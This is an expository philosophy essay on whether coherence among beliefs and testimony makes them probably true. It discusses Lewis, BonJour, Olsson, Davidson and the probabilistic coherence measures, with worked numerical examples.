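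The proof also assumes that the witnesses made their reports. Van Cleve pointed out that if the courtroom were only a scene in a dream, the witnesses' agreement would count for little. He concluded that either our beliefs about what we seem to see and remember must be highly justified without help from coherence, or merely having these experiences is enough. McGrew thinks Lewis held the first view. For Lewis, the report "I seem to remember going to the shop" is certain, and it makes "I went to the shop" slightly probable.

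A coherentist could reject the proof because she thinks the belief that a witness spoke also needs support from other beliefs. McGrew mentions this reply but knew of no one in the debate about coherence and probability who had defended it.

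## Coherence as an answer to scepticism

Lewis and BonJour thought of a person's memories and perceptions as witnesses to the world, and hoped that the agreement among them would answer a sceptic who asks why we should trust memory and perception at all. Olsson (2007) traces the idea to Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Russell wrote that most of what we call knowledge is only more or less probable opinion, but that such opinions can become very probable if they cohere. Lewis gave the first fairly detailed argument for this in 1946.

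### Memory, testimony and perception

Lewis concentrated on memory because almost everything else we believe depends on it. A woman expects the stove to burn her because she has felt hot stoves before. But all she has now is her present experience, which includes seeming to remember those stoves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, Lewis thought she could be certain that she seems to remember them, but not that things happened as she remembers. She can't check her memory against its past record, since she would have to remember that too.

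Lewis answered that whatever a person seems to remember has some credibility just because she seems to remember it, and that congruence increases this credibility. The woman seems to remember going to the shop, meeting a neighbour there and buying a melon, and there is now a melon in her kitchen. It would be a strange coincidence if these memories were all illusions and still fitted together so well. Lewis thought that congruence could in this way produce probabilities "sufficient for rational and practical reliance" (quoted by Olsson).

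An inductive defence of the first step would be circular, and Lewis did not want simply to assume the principle. He argued instead that it has no meaningful alternative. He held that a claim about reality is meaningless if no possible experience could count for or against it, and he thought this was true of the hypothesis that memory tells us nothing about the past. He concluded that "the past is knowable" is analytic, meaning true because of what its words mean. Even if he was right, this shows only that memories have some credibility, not how much.

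The philosopher C. A. J. Coady similarly used coherence to defend testimony. Most people know when they were born only because others told them, and someone who looks up her birth certificate is relying on one more report. Like Lewis, Coady accepted that each report has some credibility before anyone compares it with the others. BonJour tried to justify perceptual beliefs without this assumption, by arguing that truth best explains lasting coherence.

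### How credible is a memory?

Olsson examined these three attempts in the first part of his book *Against Coherence* (2005) and concluded that the connection between coherence and truth is too weak to answer a radical sceptic. His objection to BonJour was the proof that independent witnesses with no individual credibility gain none by agreeing. That proof does not apply to Lewis and Coady, against whom he raised different objections. Huemer (2006), in a review also titled *Against Coherence*, identifies two.

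The probability of a story depends on how credible the reports are as well as on how well they cohere. If five independent reports agree perfectly on a claim with a prior probability of 0.01, they raise its probability to about 0.71 when each report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, but only to about 0.07 when each is one and a half times as likely.

So a sceptic can grant Lewis that memories have some credibility and still ask how he knows that they have enough. Neither Lewis nor Coady gave a way to find out, so neither could infer that our memories, or the things people tell us, are probably true from the fact that they cohere.

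Lewis could answer that enough agreement makes up for weak reports. In the example, 14 of the weaker reports would support the claim more strongly than five of the stronger ones. But the degree of credibility still matters, because someone who doesn't know it can't tell whether she has enough reports. Another difficulty is how likely false reports are to match. Olsson and Shogenji (2004) found in *Can we trust our memories?* that the strong connection between congruence and probability that Lewis needed depends on the Principle of Indifference, which holds that possibilities are equally probable if there is no reason to think one more likely than another.

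Lewis seems to rely on something like this when he compares agreeing witnesses to repeated draws of a single white marble, because he took a false witness to be choosing among a great many equally possible stories. Imagine a question with 1,001 possible answers, and independent witnesses who are each right 10% of the time. If mistaken witnesses are equally likely to give any of the 1,000 false answers, two witnesses who agree are right more than 90% of the time. If half of the mistaken witnesses give the same false answer, two who agree are right only about 5% of the time. False memories may well cluster in this way. Someone who wrongly remembers locking the door this morning probably does so because she usually locks it.

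The result is especially awkward for Lewis, who rejected the Principle of Indifference in the same book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

### Whether memories are independent

Olsson also objects that Lewis, Coady and BonJour all needed the reports to be independent but gave no argument that they are. Independence is doubtful for testimony, since people repeat what they hear, and even more doubtful for memory, because memories influence each other. Someone who remembers that her uncle was at the wedding, rightly or wrongly, is more likely to remember other things that fit with his being there.

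Even partial influence between memories greatly reduces the support they give a claim. Suppose that each of the five stronger reports is a memory that occurs with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Suppose also that each memory after the first has an even chance of simply conforming to the first. A later memory then agrees with the first with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. It therefore multiplies the odds by 4/3 instead of 3. The probability of the claim after all five memories is about 0.09, compared with 0.71 when they were independent.

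Psychologists can study how much memories influence each other, but their results cannot be used to answer a sceptic about memory, because the psychologists have to remember what they found, or record it and trust the records.

### Who has to prove what

Huemer agreed that Lewis, Coady and BonJour had not shown the sceptic to be wrong. But he thought they might still have explained how our beliefs could be justified, which would be valuable. If the sceptic has the burden of proof, such an explanation may be all we need.

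Huemer's reply is a good one to a sceptic who claims that memories could not possibly justify beliefs about the past. She is mistaken if memories could be credible and independent enough for their agreement to make them very probable. The reply is weaker against someone who only asks for a reason to think that our memories are like this. If tarot readings were slightly credible and independent of one another, agreement among many of them would also make their predictions probable. Nobody thinks this gives us a reason to trust tarot cards, so we need some further reason to presume in favour of memory. BonJour in particular could not rely on Huemer's reply, since he required a believer to have a reason to think that her beliefs are likely to be true.

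### Davidson and the omniscient interpreter

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can presume that a given belief of ours is true, because beliefs are by their nature mostly true. His argument starts from what it takes to interpret someone, rather than from how likely independent reports are to agree.

Davidson thought that we can make sense of disagreement only against a background of shared belief. An explorer who hears a man say the same word in an unknown language whenever a rabbit runs past could translate it as "teapot", but then she would have to suppose that he sees teapots running through the grass and tries to catch them for dinner. She has no reason to prefer this translation, and if she translated all his words this way, she would lose any reason to think that he was talking about teapots, or about anything. In Davidson's words, "too much actual error robs a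 person of things to go wrong about".

Agreement between two people does not make them right, since they may share their mistakes. To deal with this, Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows everything. The argument, somewhat simplified, is:

1. Anyone who interprets a person must take most of that person's beliefs to be true.
2. An omniscient interpreter could interpret us.
3. She would therefore take most of our beliefs to be true.
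4. Whatever she takes to be true is true.
5. So most of our beliefs are true.

Jackman, in *Davidson, Skepticism and the Pragmatics of Justification*, points out that the interpreter doesn't have to know everything, as long as all her beliefs are true. Some critics reject the first premise, and others doubt that we can learn anything about our actual beliefs from what a merely possible interpreter would say.

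The main objection, which Jackman credits to Peter Klein, is to the second premise. Davidson showed at most that we cannot have mostly false beliefs. That could be because we have mostly true beliefs, or because, like a rock, we have no beliefs at all. An interpreter can understand us only if our words are reliably connected with things around us, and the sceptic doubts this connection.

Davidson himself gave an example in which lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and appears to recognise his friends and write articles on interpretation. But Davidson believed that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by his words, because he never learned them in contact with the things they are about. If so, a sceptic can ask how we know that we are not like Swampman. It seems to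 us that we have beliefs, but on Davidson's theory this isn't enough to show that we do.

Jackman accepts that Davidson did not refute the sceptic, but thinks he made scepticism easier to ignore. The sceptic asks whether our beliefs are rational, which assumes that we have beliefs. On Davidson's theory, the sceptic's own hypothesis implies that we have none, so the question undermines itself. Jackman admits that this will not comfort someone who is really troubled by the possibility that the hypothesis is true.

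The argument also could not rule out that a computer has only recently begun to produce our experiences. If Vicki has always been in a vat, with a computer producing her experiences, an interpreter who knew this might take her word "tree" to refer to whatever state of the computer makes her use it, and most of her beliefs would then be true. But if scientists put her in the vat last night, she learned the word from real trees, and she is wrong when she thinks there is one in front of her.

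Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, coherence has only a secondary role in it. Once we know that most of a person's beliefs are true, we have a reason to accept a new belief that fits well with them. But coherence does not explain why most of the person's beliefs are true. Simonelli thinks the argument is strongest if we read it as a form of direct realism, the view that we are in touch with the world itself and not merely with our representations of it.

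### Starting from the beliefs we have

In the last part of *Against Coherence*, Olsson proposed an answer to the sceptic based on the work of the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce. Peirce held that inquiry cannot begin from nothing. We always start with the beliefs we already have, and we can't doubt them just by deciding to. Olsson argued that only three things can make us doubt them:

- We come across new and surprising evidence.
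- Another theory explains something that ours does not.
- We discover that some of our own beliefs support another theory against ours.

A sceptic gives us no such reason for doubt. If a demon were deceiving us, our experiences would be exactly as they are now, so none of them could surprise us and make us doubt our beliefs. On this view, we are entitled to keep our beliefs without first showing that they are coherent or that coherence indicates truth.

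Remhof (2018), in *A New Peircean Response to Radical Skepticism*, describes how Olsson used this idea. The sceptic argues that I don't know that I am not being deceived, and that if I don't know this, I don't know that I have two hands. Olsson thought the sceptic must also accept the premise that if I don't know something, I should stop believing it. For example, it would be odd to admit that you don't know where you parked your car but still believe that it is behind the market. Without this premise, he thought, scepticism would have no bearing on inquiry. But if I should stop believing whatever I don't know, then I must know whatever I have no reason to stop believing. I have no reason to stop believing that I am not being deceived, so I know that I am not being deceived.

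Remhof answers that the sceptic can reject the added premise. Astronomers have good reasons to believe that dark matter exists, but they don't know that it does. The premise also seems too strong because it implies that physicists in the late 1700s, who had no reason to give up Newton's mechanics, knew it to be true, although it is false. In another 2005 work, Olsson offered a second version of the argument, in which knowledge is simply true belief. Remhof objects that the sceptic was attacking our reasons for our beliefs, and knowledge in this version doesn't require reasons.

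Huemer objected more generally that Olsson seemed to have concluded that there are only three causes of doubt because he could not think of any others. If Olsson meant that nothing else ever makes people doubt their ordinary beliefs, he was wrong, as most people who have taught epistemology to undergraduates know. In any case, a belief we cannot give up may still be unjustified. If he meant that nothing else is a rational ground for doubt, the sceptic can reply that her arguments are another.

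Huemer's criticism seems right, and a sceptic could claim that her argument is of a kind Olsson recognised. Most of us think we know that we have hands, think this requires knowing that we are not being deceived, and admit when asked that we don't know that. These opinions are inconsistent, so the sceptic has given us a reason to revise one of them, but not yet a reason to revise the belief that we know we have hands. Olsson gave up the admission that we don't know whether we are being deceived. Remhof prefers to deny that we need to know this to know that we have hands.

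### Incoherence as a reason for doubt

Olsson thinks that signs of incoherence are often a good reason to consider revising our beliefs, although coherence does not show that they are true. In the extreme case, where two beliefs contradict each other, the probability that both are true is zero, however credible or independent they are. We can therefore know that something has to change without first answering the sceptic.

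Weaker conflicts do depend on credibility. If a second, equally reliable witness denies the first witness's claim, the two reports cancel out, and anyone who had accepted the claim has good reason to investigate further.

This use of incoherence is close to what the early coherentists had in mind, if Stern (2004) reads them correctly. In *Coherence as a Test for Truth*, he argues that Bradley and Blanshard treated coherence as a test we need in inquiry because perception and memory sometimes go wrong, and that they were not trying to explain the structure of justification. Such a test can catch a mistaken memory but not a deception that leaves all our beliefs in harmony, so Vicki could apply it all her life without finding out about the vat.

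Incoherence is not always a reliable sign of error. Among the complications Lydia McGrew discussed in 2021, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that witnesses' disagreement about a difficult detail may count for very little. In one of her examples, if an event happened, the second witness gives the same exact number as the first with probability 0.4, because even honest witnesses often get such things wrong. If it didn't happen, they match with probability 0.01. If the event was initially as likely as not, a match raises its probability to about 0.98, but a contradiction lowers it only to about 0.38.

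A contradiction can even support the witnesses' story if we already suspect that one copied the other. Suppose two people have reported a robbery, and the probability that there was one is still 0.5. If there was a robbery, the probability that the second witness only copied the first is 0.5. If there wasn't, it is 0.9. A witness who copies always repeats the number of robbers. One who really saw the robbery gives a different number with probability 0.4, and one who made up his own story does so with probability 0.9. The two witnesses therefore contradict each other with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if there was a robbery, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if there wasn't. Disagreement about the number raises the probability of a robbery from 0.5 to about 0.69, while agreement lowers it to about 0.47.

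McGrew thought the best evidence in such cases is different statements that fit together, rather than exact agreement or contradiction. For example, one witness might say that the thief ran away on foot, and the other might mention that a car outside the bank wouldn't start. A witness copying the other would be unlikely to produce such a fit, and both statements can be true.

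## How coherence is measured

To claim that more coherent beliefs are more likely to be true, we need a way to tell when one set of beliefs is more coherent than another. BonJour's five criteria often can't settle this, and in 1999 he still thought that "the precise nature of coherence remains a largely unsolved problem" (quoted in Koscholke, Schippers and Stegmann 2018, *New Hope for Relative Overlap Measures of Coherence*). Since the late 1990s philosophers have tried to do better with coherence measures, which are formulas for calculating how coherent a set of propositions is from their probabilities.

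Under Lewis's definition, a set is either congruent or not, with no degrees. The definition also gives the wrong answer in a case that Olsson takes from his work with Bovens. In a certain town, all and only students like to party, and all and only octogenarians watch birds. A detective hears that a murder suspect is a student, likes to party, is an octogenarian and watches birds. These four claims are congruent because each is certain given the other three, but the story is hardly coherent. Suppose that of 1,000 possible suspects, 100 are students, 100 are octogenarians and 2 are both. The probability that the suspect is an octogenarian is 0.1, but it falls to 0.02 if the suspect is a student. Lewis's test does not detect this conflict because it compares each claim with all the others together, and one of those always guarantees it.

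### Agreement and striking agreement

A set's joint probability, the probability that all its members are true, is one possible measure of its coherence, since one thing wrong with the detective's story is that it is very unlikely to be true as a whole. But this measure can assign the same coherence to sets whose members agree to different degrees. Suppose ten people, including Steve, are equally likely to have committed a robbery. Two witnesses both name Steve. Of two others, one says "Steve, Martin or David" and the other says "Steve, John or James". In each pair, both reports are true only if Steve did it, so both pairs have a joint probability of 0.1, even though the first two witnesses agree completely and the other two do not. Using joint probability would also make the claim that more coherent sets are more probable true by definition, and so uninformative.

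Two simple measures do better. David Glass and Olsson independently proposed the overlap measure in 2002:

overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

It ranges from 0, when A and B cannot both be true, to 1, when neither can be true without the other. Shogenji had proposed a different measure in 1999:

Shogenji measure = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

This is how many times more probable A becomes if B is true. It equals 1 when A and B are independent, it is lower when they count against each other, and it has no upper limit. Both formulas extend to larger sets in the obvious way. For the ten suspects they give:

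| What the two witnesses report | Both true | At least one true | Overlap | Shogenji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Steve" and "Steve" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| "Steve, Martin or David", twice | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.33 |
| "Steve, Martin or David" and "Steve, John or James" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.11 |

Both measures put the witnesses who only partly agree last, but they treat the two cases of full agreement differently. If coherence is agreement, two witnesses who report exactly the same thing are as coherent as possible, however vague their report is. But it is more striking for two witnesses to pick out the same one man in ten than the same three. Olsson suggested that the overlap measure captures the degree of agreement and the Shogenji measure how striking the agreement is. If more witnesses name Steve, the overlap stays at 1, while the Shogenji measure rises to 100 for three witnesses and 1,000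 for four.

The Shogenji measure depends on how rare the reported facts are, which can produce odd results. *Coherence and probability* (Roche 2013) discusses a murder case from Igor Douven and Wouter Meijs. The murderer lives in a city of ten million people, of whom 1,059 are Japanese, 1,059 own a samurai sword, and 9 are both. The Shogenji measure for the claims that the murderer is Japanese and that he owns a samurai sword is about 80. Suppose instead that he lives on a street of 100 people, of whom 10 are Japanese, 10 own a samurai sword, and 9 are both. The measure falls to 9, although nearly every Japanese person on the street owns a sword, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the city. The overlap measure rises from 0.004 to 0.82, which seems much more accurate.

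There may be no fact about which of two sets is more coherent when the two intuitions conflict. In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, Bovens and Hartmann imagine a search for a corpse in Tokyo, on a map divided into 100 equally likely squares. One source says that it is in squares 41 to 60, and another says 51 to 70. Reports of 50 to 60 and 51 to 61 would clearly be more coherent, and both measures would be higher. Reports of 26 to 60 and 41 to 75 would share a larger part of the total area reported, but they would also be vaguer. The overlap rises from 0.33 to 0.4, while the Shogenji measure falls from 2.5 to 1.6. Bovens and Hartmann think we cannot judge whether this pair or the original is more coherent.

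They therefore proposed a ranking that leaves some pairs of sets unranked. They take the probability that all the reports are true, given that the sources made them, and divide it by what that probability would be if every source had reported exactly the area of overlap. One set is more coherent than another only if its ratio is higher however reliable the sources are. If each source is ten times as likely to make its report when it is true as when it is false, the ratio is 0.86 for the original reports and 0.89 for the vaguer ones. If each source is only twice as likely, the ratios are 0.87 and 0.84. Because the order reverses, neither set counts as more coherent.

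### Support among subsets

The overlap measure also fails when a new report resolves a conflict between earlier ones. In a case from Bovens and Hartmann, we hear that someone's pet Tweety is a bird and that it lives on the ground. Most birds fly, so the reports conflict. Then we learn that Tweety is a penguin, and the reports fit together. Suppose the probability is 0.01 that Tweety is a penguin, 0.49 that it is a bird that doesn't live on the ground, 0.49 that it lives on the ground but isn't a bird, and 0.01 that it is none of these. The overlap is 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.01, both before and after we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

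Koscholke and Schippers (2016), in *Against relative overlap measures of coherence*, proved that adding a proposition to a set can never increase its overlap, which is the probability that all the propositions are true divided by the probability that at least one is. An extra proposition cannot raise the first probability or lower the second.

The Shogenji measure rises from 0.04 to 4 in the Tweety example, as it should, but Jonah Schupbach pointed out a different weakness. Suppose there are eight equally likely suspects and three witnesses. In the first case, the witnesses say that the robber was suspect 1, 2 or 3; 1, 2 or 4; and 1, 3 or 4. In the second, they say 1, 2 or 3; 1, 4 or 5; and 1, 6 or 7. Any two witnesses agree on two suspects in the first case but only one in the second, so the first set of claims seems more coherent. But the Shogenji measure is 2.37 in both cases, because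 it ignores how smaller groups of claims within the set are related.

Branden Fitelson's measure of 2003 takes these smaller groups into account. Douven and Meijs turned his approach into a general recipe in 2007:

1. List every way of choosing two groups of claims that have no member in common.
2. For each choice, measure how strongly the claims in one group, taken together, support those in the other.
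3. Take the average.

The recipe needs a measure of support, and Douven and Meijs preferred the simplest: the probability of a claim given the evidence minus its probability without that evidence. For the three claims about Tweety, this measure gives twelve values.

| If it is true that Tweety is a … | … the probability that it is a … | changes from | to | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ground-dweller | bird | 0.5 | 0.02 | −0.48 |
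| bird | ground-dweller | 0.5 | 0.02 | −0.48 |
| penguin | bird | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| penguin | ground-dweller | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| bird | penguin | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| ground-dweller | penguin | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| ground-dweller and penguin | bird | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| bird and penguin | ground-dweller | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| bird and ground-dweller | penguin | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| penguin | bird and ground-dweller | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
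| ground-dweller | bird and penguin | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| bird | ground-dweller and penguin | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The values add up to 3.06, so the average is about 0.26. Without the claim that Tweety is a penguin, there are only two values, both −0.48. Positive averages indicate coherence and negative ones incoherence, so adding the claim makes an incoherent set coherent.

Fitelson measured support differently. He compared how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false:

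support = (P(evidence | claim) − P(evidence | not-claim)) / (P(evidence | claim) + P(evidence | not-claim))

The result lies between −1 and 1, and Fitelson set it at 1 whenever the evidence entails the claim and at −1 whenever it rules the claim out. Mark Siebel objected to the measure in *On Fitelson's measure of coherence* (2004). In his example, as Roche presents it, there are ten equally likely murder suspects. Two are robbers but not pickpockets, two are pickpockets but not robbers, and six are both. The claims that the murderer is a robber and that he is a pickpocket seem to fit together well, since most of the suspects are both. But the probability that he is a pickpocket is 0.75 if he is a robber and 1 if he is not. Fitelson's measure is therefore (0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 1), or about −0.14, so the claims count as slightly incoherent.

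A defender of Fitelson could accept this result, because each claim does make the other slightly less likely. The result in an example of Meijs's is harder to accept. An island has 100 grey rabbits with two ears, one grey rabbit with one ear, and one albino with two. For the claims that a rabbit is grey and that it has two ears, the measure is −0.005. If the two odd rabbits are instead both albinos with one ear, it is 1, the highest possible value. A trivial difference in two of the 102 rabbits turns a slightly incoherent pair of claims into a perfectly coherent one.

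Roche uses the same method but measures the support for a claim by its probability given the evidence. His measure runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the neutral point. It gives 0.75 for the robber and pickpocket, and 0.99 and 1 for the rabbits. For Tweety, it rises from 0.02 to 0.51 once we know about the penguin. The drawback is that two claims can count as coherent merely because each is probable. Two unrelated claims that each have a probability of 0.9, for example, score 0.9.

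Roche defends this by arguing that coherence is greatest when claims entail each other. Two equivalent claims that are both certain cannot make each other more probable, so measures based on raising probability treat them as neutral. He also points out that the Shogenji and Douven-Meijs measures are undefined if a claim is necessarily false, because they then require dividing by zero. Adding one arithmetical mistake, such as the belief that 3⁸ is greater than 6,562, to a large and coherent set of beliefs reduces the overlap to 0. On Roche's own measure, the enlarged set scores above 0 but always below 1/3, which still counts as incoherent. His measure therefore does not by itself help a coherentist who thinks that someone with inconsistent beliefs can be justified.

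Olsson objects more generally that subset measures require too much calculation and too many probabilities, and that they lead to excessive support, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports from his 2022 book. For n claims, the recipe produces 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 values, because each claim can go in the evidence, in what it supports, or in neither, and we leave out the cases where either of the first two groups is empty. That makes 12 values for three claims, 602 for six, and more than three billion for twenty. The calculations also require the probability of every combination of claims being true together, and twenty claims have over a million combinations. Nobody can assess the coherence of her beliefs in this way, which matters if, as BonJour thought, a person must be able to tell that her beliefs are coherent.

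Averaging can also hide the kind of conflict that led philosophers to look at subsets. With the numbers given earlier for the student and octogenarian, the measure of Douven and Meijs is about 0.34, so the detective's story counts as coherent. Being a student conflicts with being an octogenarian, but the ties between being a student and liking parties, and between being an octogenarian and watching birds, affect so many of the 50 values that they outweigh the conflict. The overlap is only 0.01, and Roche's measure is 0.41, just below neutral.

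### Agreement against dependence

Meijs tried to fix the overlap measure by averaging the overlaps of a set's subsets. On this measure, the coherence of the claims about Tweety rises from 0.010 to 0.015 when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. But Koscholke and Schippers proved that a set can never be more coherent on this measure than its most coherent pair. The claims that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety is a penguin have an overlap of 0.02, so adding that Tweety lives on the ground lowers their coherence, even though all penguins live on the ground.

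Koscholke and Schippers, with Alexander Stegmann, later repaired the overlap measure by using its formula as the measure of support in Douven and Meijs's recipe. Overlap is the same in both directions, so three claims require only six values. For Tweety, five of them are between 0.01 and 0.02. The sixth is the overlap between being a penguin and being a bird that lives on the ground, which is 1 because the only birds in the example that live on the ground are penguins. The average rises from 0.01 to 0.18 when we learn that Tweety is a penguin, and this is higher than the value for any pair of the claims. The new measure requires half as many values as other subset measures, but still needs 28,501 for ten claims.

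It also satisfies a principle they call Agreement. If every group of claims in a set is more probable given any other group in one situation than in another, the set is more coherent in the first situation. Fitelson's principle of Dependence sounds equally right. It says that a set's coherence is above a neutral value if its claims support each other, at that value if they are independent, and below it if they count against each other. Michael Schippers proved that no measure can satisfy both principles. Koscholke and colleagues concluded that coherence has two aspects, and that philosophers should look for the best measure of each.

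Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, reject Agreement instead. In their example, Mr A and Ms B may each attend a party. In one situation, A goes with probability 0.9, and B tends to avoid him, so she goes with probability 0.6 if he does and 0.9 if he doesn't. In the other, A goes with probability 0.1, and B enjoys his company, so she goes with probability 0.5 if he does and 0.1 if he doesn't. Two witnesses report that A went and that B went. Hartmann and Trpin think these reports clearly fit together better when B enjoys A's company. But each report is more probable given the other when she avoids him (0.86 for A given B and 0.6 for B given A, compared with 0.36 and 0.5), so Agreement implies the opposite.

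The example also shows why the principles conflict. Under Dependence, the reports' coherence is below the neutral value when B avoids A and above it when she likes him, but Agreement requires an incompatible order.

Hartmann and Trpin's measure divides the overlap of a set of claims by the overlap they would have if they were independent and each kept its current probability. When B avoids A, the overlap is 0.545, compared with 0.589 if their decisions were independent, so the measure is 0.93. When she likes him, the overlap is 0.263, compared with 0.062, so the measure is 4.2. As with the Shogenji measure, 1 is neutral and more specific agreement scores higher. But the new measure also distinguishes Schupbach's two groups of witnesses, giving 3.6 when each pair agrees on two suspects and 2.0 when each pair agrees on only one. Calculating it requires only the probability of each claim, the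 probability that all are true, and the probability that none is, so it can be calculated even for large sets.

The measure satisfies Dependence for two or three claims, but not always for four or more. Hartmann and Trpin welcome this because they think Dependence is too strict for large sets. In a set of a million claims, strong support among most of them might reasonably outweigh a slight conflict involving a few. Dependence also rarely applies to larger sets. Among 10,000 random probability distributions, it applied to 2,400 sets of three claims, 227 sets of four, 9 sets of five, and none of six.

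Another of Hartmann and Trpin's arguments against Dependence is a problem for their own measure. In a certain town, people read books and wear raincoats more often when it rains, but few people read, whatever the weather. So the claims that it is raining, that someone is reading and that she is wearing a raincoat support each other but overlap little, and Hartmann and Trpin doubt that they are coherent. The overlap is much greater if the second claim is instead that she is not reading. Yet on the probabilities they give, their measure is 2.4 for the original claims and 1.4 for the changed ones.

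The student and octogenarian are a more serious problem. The new measure for the detective's story is about 35 and the Shogenji measure is 20, so both count the story as highly coherent. The story does fit together much better than four independent claims would, but only because it consists of two pairs of strongly connected claims. The two pairs are almost incompatible with each other. Hartmann and Trpin's idea that strong support can outweigh some conflict is plausible for a million claims, but here it lets two strong connections outweigh the conflict that makes the story incoherent.

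Philosophers have not agreed on a measure. Olsson still defends overlap, which he now presents as a precise and useful replacement for the everyday idea of coherence rather than an analysis of it. Others judge measures by how well they perform in Hartmann and Trpin's computer simulations or how well they match people's judgements.

### What coherence depends on

Luca Moretti and Ken Akiba argue in *Probabilistic Measures of Coherence and the Problem of Belief Individuation* that probabilistic measures in general have a problem, because the degree of coherence depends on how we divide information into beliefs. For example, the three claims about Tweety have an overlap of 0.01. If we combine two of them into the single claim that Tweety is a bird that lives on the ground, and keep the claim that it is a penguin, the overlap rises to 1 and the Shogenji measure rises from 4 to 100, even though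 the information is the same.

Olsson answers that coherence is a property of the contents of a number of reports, not of an unordered set of propositions, as the objection assumes. He represents these contents as a list, in which the same proposition can occur more than once. A set could not distinguish ten witnesses who all name Steve from one who does, since in both cases it would contain only the proposition that Steve did it. This is a good answer for witnesses, because we can count their reports. It is less convincing for beliefs, because it isn't obvious whether someone who thinks that Tweety is a bird that lives on the ground has one belief or two.

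All of these measures assume what Huemer called the Content Determination Thesis, that a set's degree of coherence depends only on the probabilities of the reported contents and of their combinations. It doesn't matter who made the reports, how reliable the witnesses were, or whether they had spoken to each other. The two witnesses who name Steve have an overlap of 1 and a Shogenji measure of 10 whether they saw him, guessed, or invented the story together. These differences greatly affect how likely it is that Steve did it, but not how well the two reports fit together. Bovens and Hartmann's ranking also follows this rule, because it places one set above another only when the order is the same at every level of reliability. Huemer has questioned the assumption, whereas Olsson regards it as one of the clearest intuitions we have about coherence.

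## What it means for more coherent beliefs to be more likely true

Even without an agreed measure, we can often see that one set of beliefs is more coherent than another, especially when a new belief explains why the old ones seemed to conflict. In *What Price Coherence?* (1994), Klein and Warfield used a case of this kind to argue that more coherent beliefs are often less likely to be true. Their article started a debate in the journal *Analysis*, much of it about how to interpret the claim that more coherent beliefs are more likely to be true. Participants disagreed about whether to compare whole sets or single beliefs, and about what to hold equal. Later writers argued that we must also take into account that somebody holds the beliefs.

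### Mr Dunnit's twin

Klein and Warfield described two ways to make a set of beliefs more coherent. A person can drop a belief that causes trouble, or she can add one that removes the trouble. The detective in the story of Mr Dunnit does the second. Her beliefs fit together much better once she comes to believe that the witness who gave him an alibi really saw his identical twin.

But they are now less likely to be true together. Suppose that her original beliefs are all true with probability 0.5, and that if they are, the twin exists with probability 0.9. The probability that the enlarged set is all true is then 0.45. Any added belief lowers the probability, unless it is certain or follows from the others. Klein and Warfield concluded that "coherence, per se, is not truth conducive".

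Olsson (2018), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, analyses the argument as a conflict among three claims:

1. The more coherent a system of beliefs is, the more probable it is.
2. Adding a belief to a system makes the system less probable, unless the belief is certain or follows from the rest.
3. Some additions of this kind make the system more coherent.

The third claim is hard to deny, since adding the twin removes an unexplained anomaly and so increases coherence by BonJour's fifth criterion. Klein and Warfield rejected the first claim. Their critics either replaced it with a claim closer to what coherentists need or questioned the second.

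### Judging beliefs one at a time

Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepted the arithmetic but thought it measured the wrong thing. If a system is better justified only when it is less likely to contain any falsehood, nobody can improve her justification by acquiring new evidence, because each new piece adds a belief that might be false. That would be a strange result on any theory of justification.

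Merricks argued that our aim is to have true beliefs, which is different from having a system with no false ones. Someone with 100 independent beliefs, each with a probability of 0.99, has only a 0.37 chance of being right about all of them, but she can expect to be right about 99. She could improve her chance of avoiding all error by believing almost nothing. Merricks therefore proposed that justification is truth-conducive if, other things equal, a particular belief is more likely to be true the better justified it is.

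By this standard, the detective's story supports coherence. Suppose the motive and the eyewitnesses alone give Dunnit's guilt a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, and the distant witness's statement is ten times as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty. Her statement reduces the odds to 19 to 10, a probability of about 0.66. If she really saw the twin, her statement no longer counts against his guilt, and the probability returns to 0.95. None of the detective's other original beliefs becomes less probable.

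Merricks thought that BonJour, too, was concerned with particular beliefs and was speaking loosely when he wrote as if the aim were a true system. This reading is hard to reconcile with BonJour's long-run argument, which is about whole systems. But BonJour concluded only that such a system is approximately true, and adding one more probable belief does little to make that less likely.

Merricks did not persuade Klein and Warfield, who replied in *No help for the coherentist* (1996). Merricks's reply has a serious weakness. His figure of 0.95 is the probability that Dunnit is guilty if the twin exists. If the detective had made up the twin, her belief in him would raise the probability of guilt in the same way, because the twin, if he existed, would still explain the alibi. We need to know how likely her beliefs are to be true given that she holds them, and Merricks's comparison doesn't establish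 that.

In *The Problem of Coherence and Truth Redux*, Schippers (2015) tested Merricks's idea on the existing coherence measures. In the simplest version of the test, whenever two sets share a belief, that belief must be more probable given the rest of the more coherent set. Every measure failed. The overlap measure, for example, fails in a case with ten equally likely suspects. The belief that the culprit is one of suspects 1 to 5 has a probability of 0.8 given that he is one of suspects 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the overlap between these two claims is 0.67. Given that he is suspect 1, the belief has a probability of 1, but the overlap is only 0.2.

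Merricks could answer that other things were not equal, since the claim that it was suspect 1 is much more specific. Schippers also tried a more cautious version, in which a set of beliefs becomes more coherent given new information only if every relation of support within it grows stronger. Of the measures built from relations of support, only the one Roche favours passed this test. Schippers says this is unsurprising because that measure consists of the same probabilities that the test requires to increase.

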